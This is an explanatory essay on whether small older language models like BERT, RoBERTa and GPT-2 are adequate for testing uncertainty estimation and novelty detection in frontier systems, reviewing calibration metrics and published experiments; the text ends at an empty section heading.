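# Are Small Older Language Models Such as BERT and GPT-2 Adequate for Testing Uncertainty and Novelty Detection in Frontier Systems?

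## What is being tested, and on which models

A language model writes false answers as fluently as true ones, so users need another way to tell when to trust it. Two lines of research address this need. Uncertainty estimation gives each output a number for how likely it is to be right. Novelty detection, mostly called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in the technical literature, flags inputs that differ from a chosen set of familiar ones. A hospital or bank can then send the doubtful cases to a person.

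Researchers developed many of the standard methods on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three models from 2018 and 2019. The leading systems of late 2026 are far larger, are trained on different data and are used for different tasks. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) retested the usual detectors on LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, because scale, training objective and manner of use had all changed and the earlier findings might not hold. Whether they do depends a good deal on the finding.

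### BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

All three are transformers, networks that compute a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a text using the vectors of other tokens. A token is a word or part of a word.

BERT is an encoder, which means it turns text into vectors and does not generate text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. During training, 15% of the tokens were hidden, and the network learned to predict them from the words on both sides. It also learned to predict whether one passage actually followed another.

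To turn BERT into a classifier, a researcher adds one output layer and fine-tunes every parameter on labelled examples, such as 67,000 sentences marked as positive or negative in sentiment. Every input begins with a special marker, and the network's final vector for that marker (768 numbers in the smaller BERT, 1,024 in the larger) represents the whole text. The output layer computes one score per label from that vector, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Most early detection methods use either the highest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability, as a confidence score, or the vector itself to measure how far a new input lies from the training examples. Devlin and colleagues warn that the marker's vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence until the model is fine-tuned, so a detector that uses it depends on the fine-tuning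 as much as on BERT.

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept the design of the larger BERT, with 355 million parameters, but changed the training. They dropped the next-sentence prediction task, used 160GB of text instead of 16GB, and trained for longer. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 86.6% to 90.2%. Because the model's size hardly changed, this gain is a reason for caution about any later comparison that treats parameter count as the difference between old and new models.

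GPT-2 is a decoder, which predicts each word from the words before it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced it as a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40GB of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI released it in stages, in versions of 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so two experiments "on GPT-2" can use models that differ thirteenfold in size. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) showed that GPT-2 had some ability to answer questions about a document without training for that task.

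Detection work often uses GPT-2 to score text. The model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and the average log probability indicates how surprising the passage is. This is usually reported as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty was equivalent, on average, to choosing among 20 equally likely words. OpenAI noticed early on that the quality of GPT-2's samples was linked to how familiar the subject was. About half were reasonable on subjects that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical or esoteric ones.

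### A frontier system in late 2026

The difference people mention first is size, which is hard to state exactly. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic has not disclosed the parameter count, architecture or training methods of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The firmest figures come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The model card for one such model, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 8,000 times as many as RoBERTa. But Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts with 896 subnetworks, and it sends each token through only 16 of them, plus two that every token shares. About 104 billion parameters are used to process any one token, roughly 290 times RoBERTa's total. Either ratio is a fair measure of how much bigger Kimi K3 is, but a trend line from BERT to Kimi K3 will look quite different depending on which parameter count is plotted. Kimi K3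 also accepts about a million tokens at once, compared with 512 for BERT.

The training text has grown by a similar factor. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for an earlier model in the same series. For GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest category on the European Union's form, and also lists images, audio and video.

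I suspect most people in the field would say that post-training matters more for uncertainty than either of these, because it changes what the probabilities mean.

GPT-2's probabilities estimate how often a word follows similar text on the web. Frontier developers train this kind of network further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes post-training that aims to make the model an assistant with particular values, and the Kimi Team used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task, in real and simulated environments. After such training, a high probability may mean that an output tends to earn reward. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) report evidence in their survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, that training on human feedback can damage the calibration of a model's probabilities. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, as originally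 released, had no such further training, so experiments on them cannot show its effect.

The models also differ in how they reach an answer. A fine-tuned BERT processes the input once and returns a probability for each label. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, Claude Fable 5 always writes out its thinking before it answers, and a setting controls how much. For testing purposes, the same parameters at low and high effort are two different subjects. It is also unclear when to measure uncertainty, because the probability of the final answer depends on all the reasoning before it and can be close to 1 after a bad argument as well as a good one.

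Tools and safeguards also complicate tests of uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement emphasizes browsing and computer use, and a system that can search the web may look up the answer to a question its training never covered. Its uncertainty is then partly about whether the web page is right. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. When Fable declines a question about a virus, the cause may be a safety filter rather than uncertainty about the answer.

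Outsiders can also see much less of a frontier model than of BERT, whose internal vectors anyone can read. Yang and colleagues point out that developers who sell access to a model over the internet often withhold even the token probabilities, and distance measures need the internal vectors too. Some of the older methods may work well on the newest systems, but only the developers could test them.

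### Three abilities, and two kinds of uncertainty

"Knowing what it doesn't know" covers three abilities that need separate tests. The first is assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. That confidence can come from the model's output probabilities, from agreement among its repeated answers, or from asking it directly, as with the scores P(True) and P(IK). The second is recognizing that an input is unlike earlier ones. The third is conveying its uncertainty to the user by stating its confidence, giving a warning or declining to answer.

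Each can occur without the others. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2023 that is asked which team Messi plays for. It may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami because he changed teams after it was trained. The question's wording is not new, so a novelty detector that looks at the input has nothing to flag. The reverse happens with a bank's classifier fine-tuned only on requests to transfer money. "What is in my bank accounts?" is new to it, though a general assistant with access to the accounts could easily answer the question.

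Whether a model tells the user it is uncertain depends partly on policy. Anthropic found that, on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. A lower confidence threshold for answering would be expected to produce this pattern. The abstention rate alone doesn't show whether the newer model's internal ranking of good and bad answers is better, worse or the same.

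Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the question. Yang and colleagues use the example of a fair coin, where no further training will improve on a prediction of 50% for heads. A model might also answer 50% because it has never encountered the subject of a question. The output is the same in both cases, but more data could reduce the uncertainty only in the second.

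The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is harder to draw in language. "She watched the man with binoculars" has two readings, and a reader can't tell which is meant from general knowledge alone. That makes the uncertainty look aleatoric, but one more sentence of context would remove it. Whether uncertainty counts as removable therefore depends on what information one allows, and Yang and colleagues caution that the distinction has limits. It is still useful in practice. For example, some methods first ask the model for clarifications of an ambiguous question, then attribute only the remaining uncertainty to missing knowledge.

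The distinction also affects which old results can apply. A sentiment classifier has two labels, and a spread of probability between them indicates uncertainty about the label. An assistant has endless possible outputs, and it may split probability between "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali", which state the same fact. If asked for a joke, it should produce a different one each time. Methods that treat variety among sampled answers as a warning sign work for the question about Rwanda's capital, once they count paraphrases as one answer, but give a false alarm on the joke.

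### Calibration and ranking in numbers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

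where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Ten answers at 90% confidence with six right give a gap of 0.3. Add ten more at 60% confidence, again with six right, and that second group has no gap. The ECE over all twenty is half of 0.3, or 0.15.

AUROC measures how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

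The two measures can disagree completely. Here are three imaginary models, each with six right answers out of ten:

| Confidence the model gives | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99% on the six right answers, 97% on the four wrong ones | 0.38 | 1 |

The last ECE is calculated with all ten answers in one group, from 90% to 100%. The middle model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. The bottom model looks very overconfident, but a user who rejected every answer with confidence below 98% would catch every error.

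Overconfidence like the bottom model's is also the easier fault to fix. With some labelled examples, one can rescale the scores to match the observed accuracy without changing the AUROC, as long as the rescaling keeps the scores in the same order. Such rescaling won't help the model that gives 60% to everything. ECE also depends on the set of questions as well as the model, so this model's perfect ECE would rise to 0.3 on harder questions where it gets only 30% right.

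OOD research also uses AUROC, but there it is the chance that an unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a familiar one. The calculation doesn't involve checking the model's answers, so an AUROC of 0.95 for OOD detection doesn't measure whether the model is right.

### What counts as novel

For a fine-tuned classifier, "in-distribution" has a definite meaning. Liu, Zhan and colleagues define it by the labelled training set, and everything that departs from that set is out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers have the training set, so they can check whether an input departs from it. If the set consists of sentences labelled for sentiment, "Who was the first American in space?" is far-OOD because it comes from another domain. If the set consists of requests to transfer money, a question about an account balance is near-OOD because it belongs to a new class in the same domain.

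This was always a convention. BERT was pretrained on English Wikipedia, which has plenty about American astronauts, so the question about space was foreign to the sentiment task but probably not to BERT. With a small classifier that hardly matters, because the labelled set also defines the job, and the classifier cannot sensibly handle anything outside it.

A frontier system has no such list. OpenAI's summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra gives only categories: the public web archive Common Crawl, material from OpenAI's own crawler dating from about March 2013 to May 2026, private datasets, conversations from ChatGPT users who have not opted out, work that OpenAI commissioned from professionals, and synthetic text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. An outsider cannot use these to check whether the data includes a particular sentence. Even a full list would not settle whether the sentence's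 content was new to the model, because the data could contain many paraphrases of a sentence without the sentence itself, and an earlier model may have written some of them to fill that gap.

The most appealing substitute is the date. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.1, so an event from August should be new to it. This works for events, although a system with a browser can read about them and cutoffs are not always clean (some of GPT-6 Astra's data dates from as late as August 2026, months after its main crawl ended). The date doesn't help identify a new kind of problem built from familiar elements. Testers can look for rare subjects instead, but to know which subjects are rare, they must estimate what the training data contained. The organization that runs the system can also choose its own reference set, such as last year's customer enquiries, and flag whatever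 differs from it. This is the small-model definition again, and it is useful, but it measures distance from the organization's past business and doesn't show whether the model can handle what is flagged.

To compare LLaMA fairly with RoBERTa, Liu, Zhan and colleagues kept the same sentence-classification datasets to define which sentences counted as familiar. Their results show how well LLaMA's vectors separate one set of sentences from another, but not whether LLaMA's training data included the "unfamiliar" sentences. It may well have, since researchers have shared such test sets online for years.

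### Four things that might carry over

"Does the result carry over?" can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

The exact score is the hardest result to carry over from a small model to a large one. Liu, Zhan and colleagues used cosine distance to separate familiar banking requests from unfamiliar ones, and measured an AUROC of 0.891 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 0.956 on the 65-billion-parameter version. An alarm threshold based on the smaller model's figures would have given the wrong error rate on the larger one, even though both models belong to the same family and were tested on the same data.

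Predicting the direction of an effect requires less evidence than predicting its magnitude. Yang and colleagues describe a large comparison of classifiers in which bigger models generally gave more accurate confidence estimates. If that trend holds, a frontier system should be better calibrated than BERT, though the old experiments cannot show by how much. But post-training may worsen calibration, so the trend could hold for model size and still give the wrong prediction for the product people use.

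Engineers usually want a ranking of methods so they can choose which detector to install. A change of model can reorder methods that perform almost equally well while leaving larger differences intact. On the same banking requests, Mahalanobis distance beat cosine distance by 0.005 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and lost to it by 0.005 on the 65-billion-parameter one, differences too small to justify choosing one over the other. But both distances beat the maximum softmax probability by more than 0.12 at either size.

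The last item is the mechanism, or why a method works, which can differ between models even when their scores are similar. RoBERTa and LLaMA both detect far-OOD inputs almost perfectly without fine-tuning. But the vectors of BERT-family models lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated sentences point in similar directions. This is a problem for cosine distance, which compares only directions. Liu, Zhan and colleagues found that LLaMA's vectors are much more evenly spread, and they think this is why cosine distance works well on LLaMA. An engineer who distrusted cosine distance because of BERT would have rejected the detector they recommend for LLaMA.

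## Experiments on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

In the standard experiment of the early 2020s, researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model, usually the smaller version of BERT or RoBERTa (110 to 125 million parameters), on a labelled dataset. They then tested it on held-out examples from that dataset and on text from a different source. A useful uncertainty score would be higher for the text from the different source.

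### Confidence as a novelty alarm

The simplest detector flags an input when the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier gives its top label, falls below a threshold. If a sentiment classifier gives "positive" 55% and "negative" 45%, the score is 0.55, close to the minimum of 0.5 for two labels.

This requires nothing extra, but it assumes that a classifier will be less confident about text unlike its training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't ensure that. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the classifier has to divide them between "positive" and "negative" even for a weather report, and it may give one label a very high probability.

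Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained a range of classifiers on short film reviews and then gave them text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions. They set each threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts and counted how many film reviews also set off the alarm. These are the averages over the five datasets:

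| Classifier | False alarms at 95% detection | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) with word2vec word vectors | 92.2% | 0.493 |
| Convolutional network with GloVe word vectors | 63.1% | 0.725 |
| DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) | 42.5% | 0.831 |
| BERT, smaller version | 33.0% | 0.881 |
| BERT, larger version | 30.5% | 0.884 |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 43.0% | 0.887 |

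Pretraining made a large difference. A simple word-count model, not in the table, had an AUROC of 0.17 on the newsgroup posts, so it was usually more confident about posts on motorcycles and computer hardware than about the film reviews it was trained to classify. Tripling the size of BERT made almost no difference.

RoBERTa has the best AUROC in the table but more false alarms than either BERT model. Much of the problem is in the image captions, where RoBERTa had 61% false alarms against 22% for the smaller BERT. AUROC averages over every threshold, while the false alarm rate depends on the few unfamiliar texts about which the classifier is most confident. RoBERTa was evidently very confident about some captions. So even among these small models, the choice of measure can change which one looks best.

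The same study tested whether classifiers stay accurate on new text, and larger models weren't reliably better at this either. When the test reviews changed from short expert ones to long amateur ones, the smaller BERT lost 4.4 points of accuracy and the larger one lost 5.3. RoBERTa, which is about as big as the larger BERT but was trained on much more text, lost 2.8. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the training text matters. They note that quantity can't be the whole explanation, because the GloVe word vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion.

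### Likelihoods from GPT-2

GPT-2 can detect novelty in a different way. The researcher fine-tunes it on the familiar texts without their labels, so that it learns to predict their wording. The detector then computes the perplexity of each new text and flags those with high perplexity. If GPT-2 assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the tokens of a three-token text, the text's perplexity is 4.

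In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) compared this detector with the maximum softmax probability of RoBERTa. The two models had 117 and 110 million parameters, respectively. They expected each method to work on a different kind of novelty. In a semantic shift, the features that determine the label change, as when a news classifier meets a topic it has no label for. In a background shift, the subject or style changes but the labels still apply, as when a sentiment classifier moves from films to books.

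Their argument takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose a text x consists of semantic features s and background features b, that the two are independent, and that b has nothing to do with the label y. The classifier estimates

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) p(b | y) p(y) ∝ p(s | y) p(y)

The background term cancels because p(b | y) = p(b) is the same for every label, so a background shift cannot change an ideal classifier's confidence. A language model estimates p(x) = p(s) p(b), which changes with both semantic and background shifts. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that real texts don't separate so neatly, but the results fit the prediction well. GPT-2 did better than RoBERTa on 11 of 12 background shifts, and RoBERTa did better on both semantic shifts, for example scoring 0.789 to GPT-2's 0.602 on unseen news topics.

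One test in which GPT-2 outperformed RoBERTa shows that unfamiliar text does not always lead to more errors. With short film reviews as the familiar set and Yelp reviews of businesses as the unfamiliar one, GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.987 and RoBERTa only 0.575. But RoBERTa's accuracy was 94.4% on Yelp and 93.8% on the film reviews, so lower confidence on Yelp would not have been justified, and sending every Yelp review to a human would have wasted that person's time.

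GPT-2's likelihoods also have a serious weakness, because language models give high probability to repeated phrases. Someone could get past a detector that relies on these likelihoods by repeating a phrase. On examples with "and true is true" added five times, the AUROC fell to 0.196, meaning that GPT-2 usually rated the padded text as more familiar than the normal text. On another set, where the two sentences being compared were nearly identical, the AUROC was 0.045.

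The most interesting result on scale comes from a brief experiment in which Arora and colleagues repeated one background shift and one semantic shift with larger models, of 355 million parameters for RoBERTa and 345 million for GPT-2. RoBERTa's confidence became a much better detector of the background shift and closed the gap with GPT-2, while results on the semantic shift hardly changed. Arora and colleagues speculate that the larger RoBERTa encodes some background features too. The experiment used only one pair of datasets for each type of shift, but a threefold increase in size erased a clear difference between the two methods on the background shift.

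### RoBERTa without fine-tuning

The detectors in all of these experiments used a fine-tuned model. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used the smaller RoBERTa without fine-tuning and measured how far its vector for a new text lay from its vectors for familiar texts. With newsgroup posts as the familiar set and seven other datasets as the unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was 1.000 on six of the seven and 0.990 on the last. Fine-tuned versions did worse on all seven. On one dataset, with the threshold set to accept 95% of newsgroup posts, the best fine-tuned version also accepted 24.8% of the unfamiliar texts, while the original RoBERTa accepted none.

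Plots of the vectors suggest why. Before fine-tuning, the newsgroup posts form one tight cluster, well away from other kinds of text. Fine-tuning the model to tell the topics apart splits this cluster into one group per topic, and the other kinds of text end up in the gaps between the groups.

The result reversed when the new class came from the same domain. Uppaal and colleagues split news items by topic, treating some topics as familiar and the rest as new. Without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.550, little better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.877. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa placed all the news in one cluster, so new topics overlapped with familiar ones.

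These near-perfect scores should be discounted somewhat. Several of the pairings use text intended for a completely different task, and Arora and colleagues had already objected that users rarely send a system such text. Another practical difficulty is that RoBERTa can't classify anything until someone trains it to. When Uppaal and colleagues trained only the output layer and left RoBERTa's own parameters alone, accuracy on the newsgroup topics reached just 61% after 100 passes through the data, compared with 86% within 10 passes when they trained the whole network. They advised stopping fine-tuning early, because detection got worse as training went on. An organization could also keep an unmodified copy of RoBERTa purely as a detector, since a model this small takes little compute to run.

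### Calibration and two ways to improve it

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested whether the confidence of BERT and RoBERTa matches their accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They used three tasks, each with a familiar dataset and a harder one from another source. Without any correction, both models had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 1.8 and 2.7 percentage points on the familiar data and between 3.6 and 12.6 points on the harder data.

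They then tried two corrections. One, temperature scaling, works on a finished classifier by dividing all the label scores by a temperature, T, before softmax. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2, the scores become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The top label stays the same, so accuracy does too. The researcher chooses the T that gives the best calibration on held-out examples, which takes very little computing.

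Label smoothing changes the training instead. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model to assign a probability of 100% to the correct label and 0% to the others. With smoothing of 0.1 and three labels, the targets become 90%, 5% and 5%, so training penalizes extreme confidence even when the model is right.

In one of the tasks used to test RoBERTa, which draws on SNLI and MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In another, which draws on SWAG and HellaSWAG, it chooses which of four continuations best fits a sentence. HellaSWAG was designed to be hard for pretrained models.

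| Test set | ECE as trained | With temperature scaling | With label smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI (familiar) | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 |
| MNLI (new source) | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 |
| HellaSWAG (new source) | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 |

Temperature scaling helped on familiar data but barely reduced the error on HellaSWAG, because the temperature tuned on SWAG was too low. Tuning on SWAG gave T = 1.10, while the best value for HellaSWAG would have been 2.77. For BERT the two values were 0.99 and 3.61, so the correction made BERT slightly more confident when it should have been much less confident. Choosing the right temperature would require labelled examples of the new text, which are usually unavailable.

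Label smoothing did the opposite. It lowers confidence everywhere, which hurts calibration on data the model handles well and helps where the model is often wrong. But on MNLI, where RoBERTa was only slightly overconfident, smoothing made its calibration a little worse.

### Dropout sampling and ensembles

All these scores come from one network. Two more expensive methods measure how much the answer changes when the network itself changes a little.

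Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally disable it after training. In dropout sampling they leave it on and run the same input through the network several times. Each run uses a different random set of units and gives slightly different probabilities. The average of these probabilities is the prediction, and the disagreement between runs is a measure of uncertainty. An ensemble averages and compares the outputs of several separately trained networks in the same way.

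One common measure of disagreement is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for an even split between two labels and 0 for complete certainty. Suppose one run gives 90% to "positive" and another gives 90% to "negative". The average is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each run has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both runs give 50%, the average is again an even split, but the disagreement is zero. This is how the method tries to separate epistemic uncertainty, which shows up as disagreement, from aleatoric uncertainty, which every run shares. The maximum softmax probability of the average is 0.5 in both cases and can't distinguish them.

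These methods are tied to small models because they need so much compute and memory. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) used ten dropout runs or five networks. Five copies of the smaller BERT have 550 million parameters in total, which fit easily on one graphics card. Five copies of Kimi K3, the open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would have 14 trillion, and someone would have to train each copy. Dropout sampling avoids the extra training and storage, but ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one for every answer.

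Even on small models, computationally heavy uncertainty methods were often hard to justify. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) tested many methods on ELECTRA, a relative of BERT with 110 million parameters. On a paraphrase task, ELECTRA was right 88.4% of the time. The study simulated handing 20% of cases to a human who never makes mistakes. Choosing those cases at random would have raised overall accuracy to about 90.7%. Choosing the most uncertain cases raised it to 94.7% with the ordinary softmax score, 95.2% with a low-compute method based on Mahalanobis distance, and 96.0% with dropout sampling plus a training penalty for confident errors. The softmax score, which needs no extra computation, therefore provided most of the benefit. Ensembles did better at labelling names in text, where they cut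 a measure of undetected errors by about a third compared with the softmax score, while the low-compute methods did not help.

Xiao and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ECE most, followed by dropout sampling and then ensembles. They suspect that their ensembles were weak because all five networks started from the same pretrained model and so tended to make the same mistakes. Pretraining each network independently would fix that, but few could afford it even for BERT. Their ranking of the methods doesn't contradict that of Vazhentsev and colleagues, because temperature scaling corrects the overall level of confidence, while deciding which cases to hand to a human depends on how the cases are ordered by confidence.

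In *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) studied the effects of scarce training data. They cut English, Danish and Finnish training sets down to several sizes and compared versions of BERT with LSTMs trained from scratch. In Danish, the BERT models separated familiar text (news) from unfamiliar text (tweets) well, with an AUROC of 0.86, while the LSTMs scored between 0.50 and 0.65.

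A score that identifies tweets well may still be poor at finding a model's errors on them. Ulmer and colleagues also measured how well each model's uncertainty about a word matched its error on that word, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. For one BERT variant, the correlation fell from 0.56 on news to 0.25 on tweets. For a plain LSTM, it fell only from 0.50 to 0.47. So BERT's uncertainty was much better than the LSTM's at identifying tweets, but worse at indicating which words in a tweet the model had got wrong.

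More training data could make this worse. On the tweets, uncertainty tracked errors best in the models with the least training data. Ulmer and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning gradually erases features that would have produced higher uncertainty, which resembles what Uppaal's group saw in RoBERTa's clusters. The Danish test had only 109 unfamiliar texts, and the effect was weaker in the other languages, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't establish a general rule.

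### Changing the size of BERT

Before BERT, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that larger networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Dan and Roth, 2021) tested whether this held for pretrained transformers. It used BERT models with the same design and pretraining data but different depths (the number of layers) and widths (the size of the vectors). The smallest had 4 million parameters. The largest was BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, with 110 million.

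They also included ALBERT, which is as deep and wide as that BERT but has only 12 million parameters because it reuses the same ones in every layer. The table shows the models they trained on SNLI. The last four columns are for MNLI, the new source.

| Layers / width | ECE on SNLI | MNLI accuracy | MNLI ECE as trained | With temperature scaling | With label smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
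| 2 / 128 (4 million parameters) | 2.61 | 47.7% | 19.64 | 18.34 | 3.65 |
| 4 / 256 | 3.64 | 56.6% | 15.61 | 12.92 | 6.17 |
| 4 / 512 | 3.63 | 57.6% | 14.55 | 11.16 | 6.82 |
| 8 / 512 | 4.46 | 63.1% | 15.43 | 9.38 | 6.91 |
| 12 / 768 (BERT, 110 million) | 2.70 | 69.9% | 7.25 | 4.06 | 4.98 |
| 12 / 768 (ALBERT, 12 million) | 0.86 | 67.1% | 8.36 | 8.13 | 4.18 |

Model size made no consistent difference on familiar data. The smallest model's error matched BERT's on SNLI, was lower on film reviews (4.49 against 8.07) and was higher on pairs of questions from Quora (3.06 against 1.54). On MNLI, it was nearly three times BERT's.

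BERT, the larger model, appears to have been less cautious about unfamiliar text than the smallest model. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence on MNLI was about 77% for BERT and about 67% for the smallest model. BERT was still better calibrated because its accuracy was 22 points higher.

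With label smoothing, the smallest model had a lower ECE than BERT (3.65 versus 4.98), though the three middle sizes still had a higher one. When Dan and Roth moved from Quora questions to pairs of tweets, all four smaller BERTs, with smoothing, had a lower ECE than the full-sized one. But the smoothed 4-million-parameter model was still right on only 57% of MNLI questions, compared with 71% for the smoothed BERT. Smoothing had raised its accuracy somewhat and lowered its confidence to roughly the level of that still poor accuracy.

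ALBERT's results suggest that capacity may not depend on parameter count alone. With 12 million parameters, ALBERT had an uncorrected error of 8.36 on MNLI, close to BERT's 7.25 and far lower than the 15.43 of the eight-layer model, which has more than three times as many parameters. Depth, width or the amount of computation per word may matter more than the number of separate parameters. ALBERT's training also differed in other ways, so this one comparison isn't conclusive.

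Xiao and colleagues checked the pattern on BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, XLNet and DeBERTa, using a base version (109 to 140 million parameters) and a large version (335 to 350 million) of each. The large versions were generally better calibrated on new sources and slightly worse calibrated on familiar data, except when the task was choosing how a sentence continues. On that task, they were clearly better calibrated on familiar data too. On new sources, models with lower calibration error also tended to be more accurate, which fits the arithmetic for BERT on MNLI.

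### Good calibration with poor answers

Accuracy and calibration don't always improve together. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci (2022), in *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning*, fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on MNLI, where each question has three possible answers. BERT was right 82% of the time with an ECE of 0.155, while GPT-2 was right 53% of the time with an ECE of 0.046. These figures support their conclusion that GPT-2 was much better calibrated, even though it was far less accurate.

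A program that ignored the question and gave each of the three labels a probability of one third would also have an ECE near zero. On a second set of MNLI examples, from a different source, GPT-2's average log loss was 1.090, only slightly better than the 1.099 that program would get. Log loss penalizes a model for giving the correct answer a low probability.

The comparison is poor evidence about GPT-2 as a type of model. The 4-million-parameter BERT in Dan and Roth's experiments reached 70% on MNLI, so 53% from a model many times larger suggests that the fine-tuning went badly. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci's calibration error for BERT is also strange, because Dan and Roth measured an ECE of 4.7 points for BERT on familiar MNLI data, less than a third as much. The two groups fine-tuned nominally the same model on the same task, yet their calibration errors differed by more than most of the size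 effects in this literature. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci also do not report how much their language results varied between training runs.

### What 4 to 355 million parameters can show

The best evidence here about capacity comes from Dan and Roth, because the BERT models in their main series had the same pretraining data and basic design. A better training corpus therefore could not explain why calibration on MNLI improved with size. Any comparison of BERT with RoBERTa or a current model lacks that control. Xiao and colleagues saw an effect in the same direction in four other model families, which gives it some support beyond BERT.

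In the controlled experiments, the effect of model size on calibration depended on whether the test data was familiar, and label smoothing could reverse it. Anyone applying "larger models are better calibrated" to a frontier system therefore needs to know which of these conditions the system resembles. Post-training also changes such a system much more than label smoothing does.

The fall in ECE with model size can't continue at the same rate up to frontier scale. On MNLI, without correction, ECE fell by 12.4 points as BERT grew from 4 to 110 million parameters, or about 8.6 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, it would reach zero at around 760 million parameters and then turn negative, which is impossible. The trend must flatten or reverse somewhere above the range tested here, and Kimi K3 is far above that range, using about 104 billion parameters per token.

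The tasks were narrow too. In the calibration experiments that varied size, a model chose among two to four labels, so a few probabilities captured all of its uncertainty. None of the models wrote their own answers, and none had post-training. This gap in the evidence weakens the rankings of detection methods most, because RoBERTa's confidence already matched GPT-2's likelihoods at detecting one background shift once RoBERTa reached 355 million parameters.

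## Comparing RoBERTa with LLaMA on the same detection tasks

RoBERTa-large, the biggest encoder in most of the experiments so far, is also the small model in the most direct comparison with a modern one. Liu, Zhan and colleagues ran detection tasks from the older literature on LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, and compared the results for the 7-billion-parameter model (LLaMA-7B) with RoBERTa's. The largest LLaMA model is fairly close to Kimi K3 in parameters used per token, but none of the LLaMA models had post-training.

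### The tasks and the four detectors

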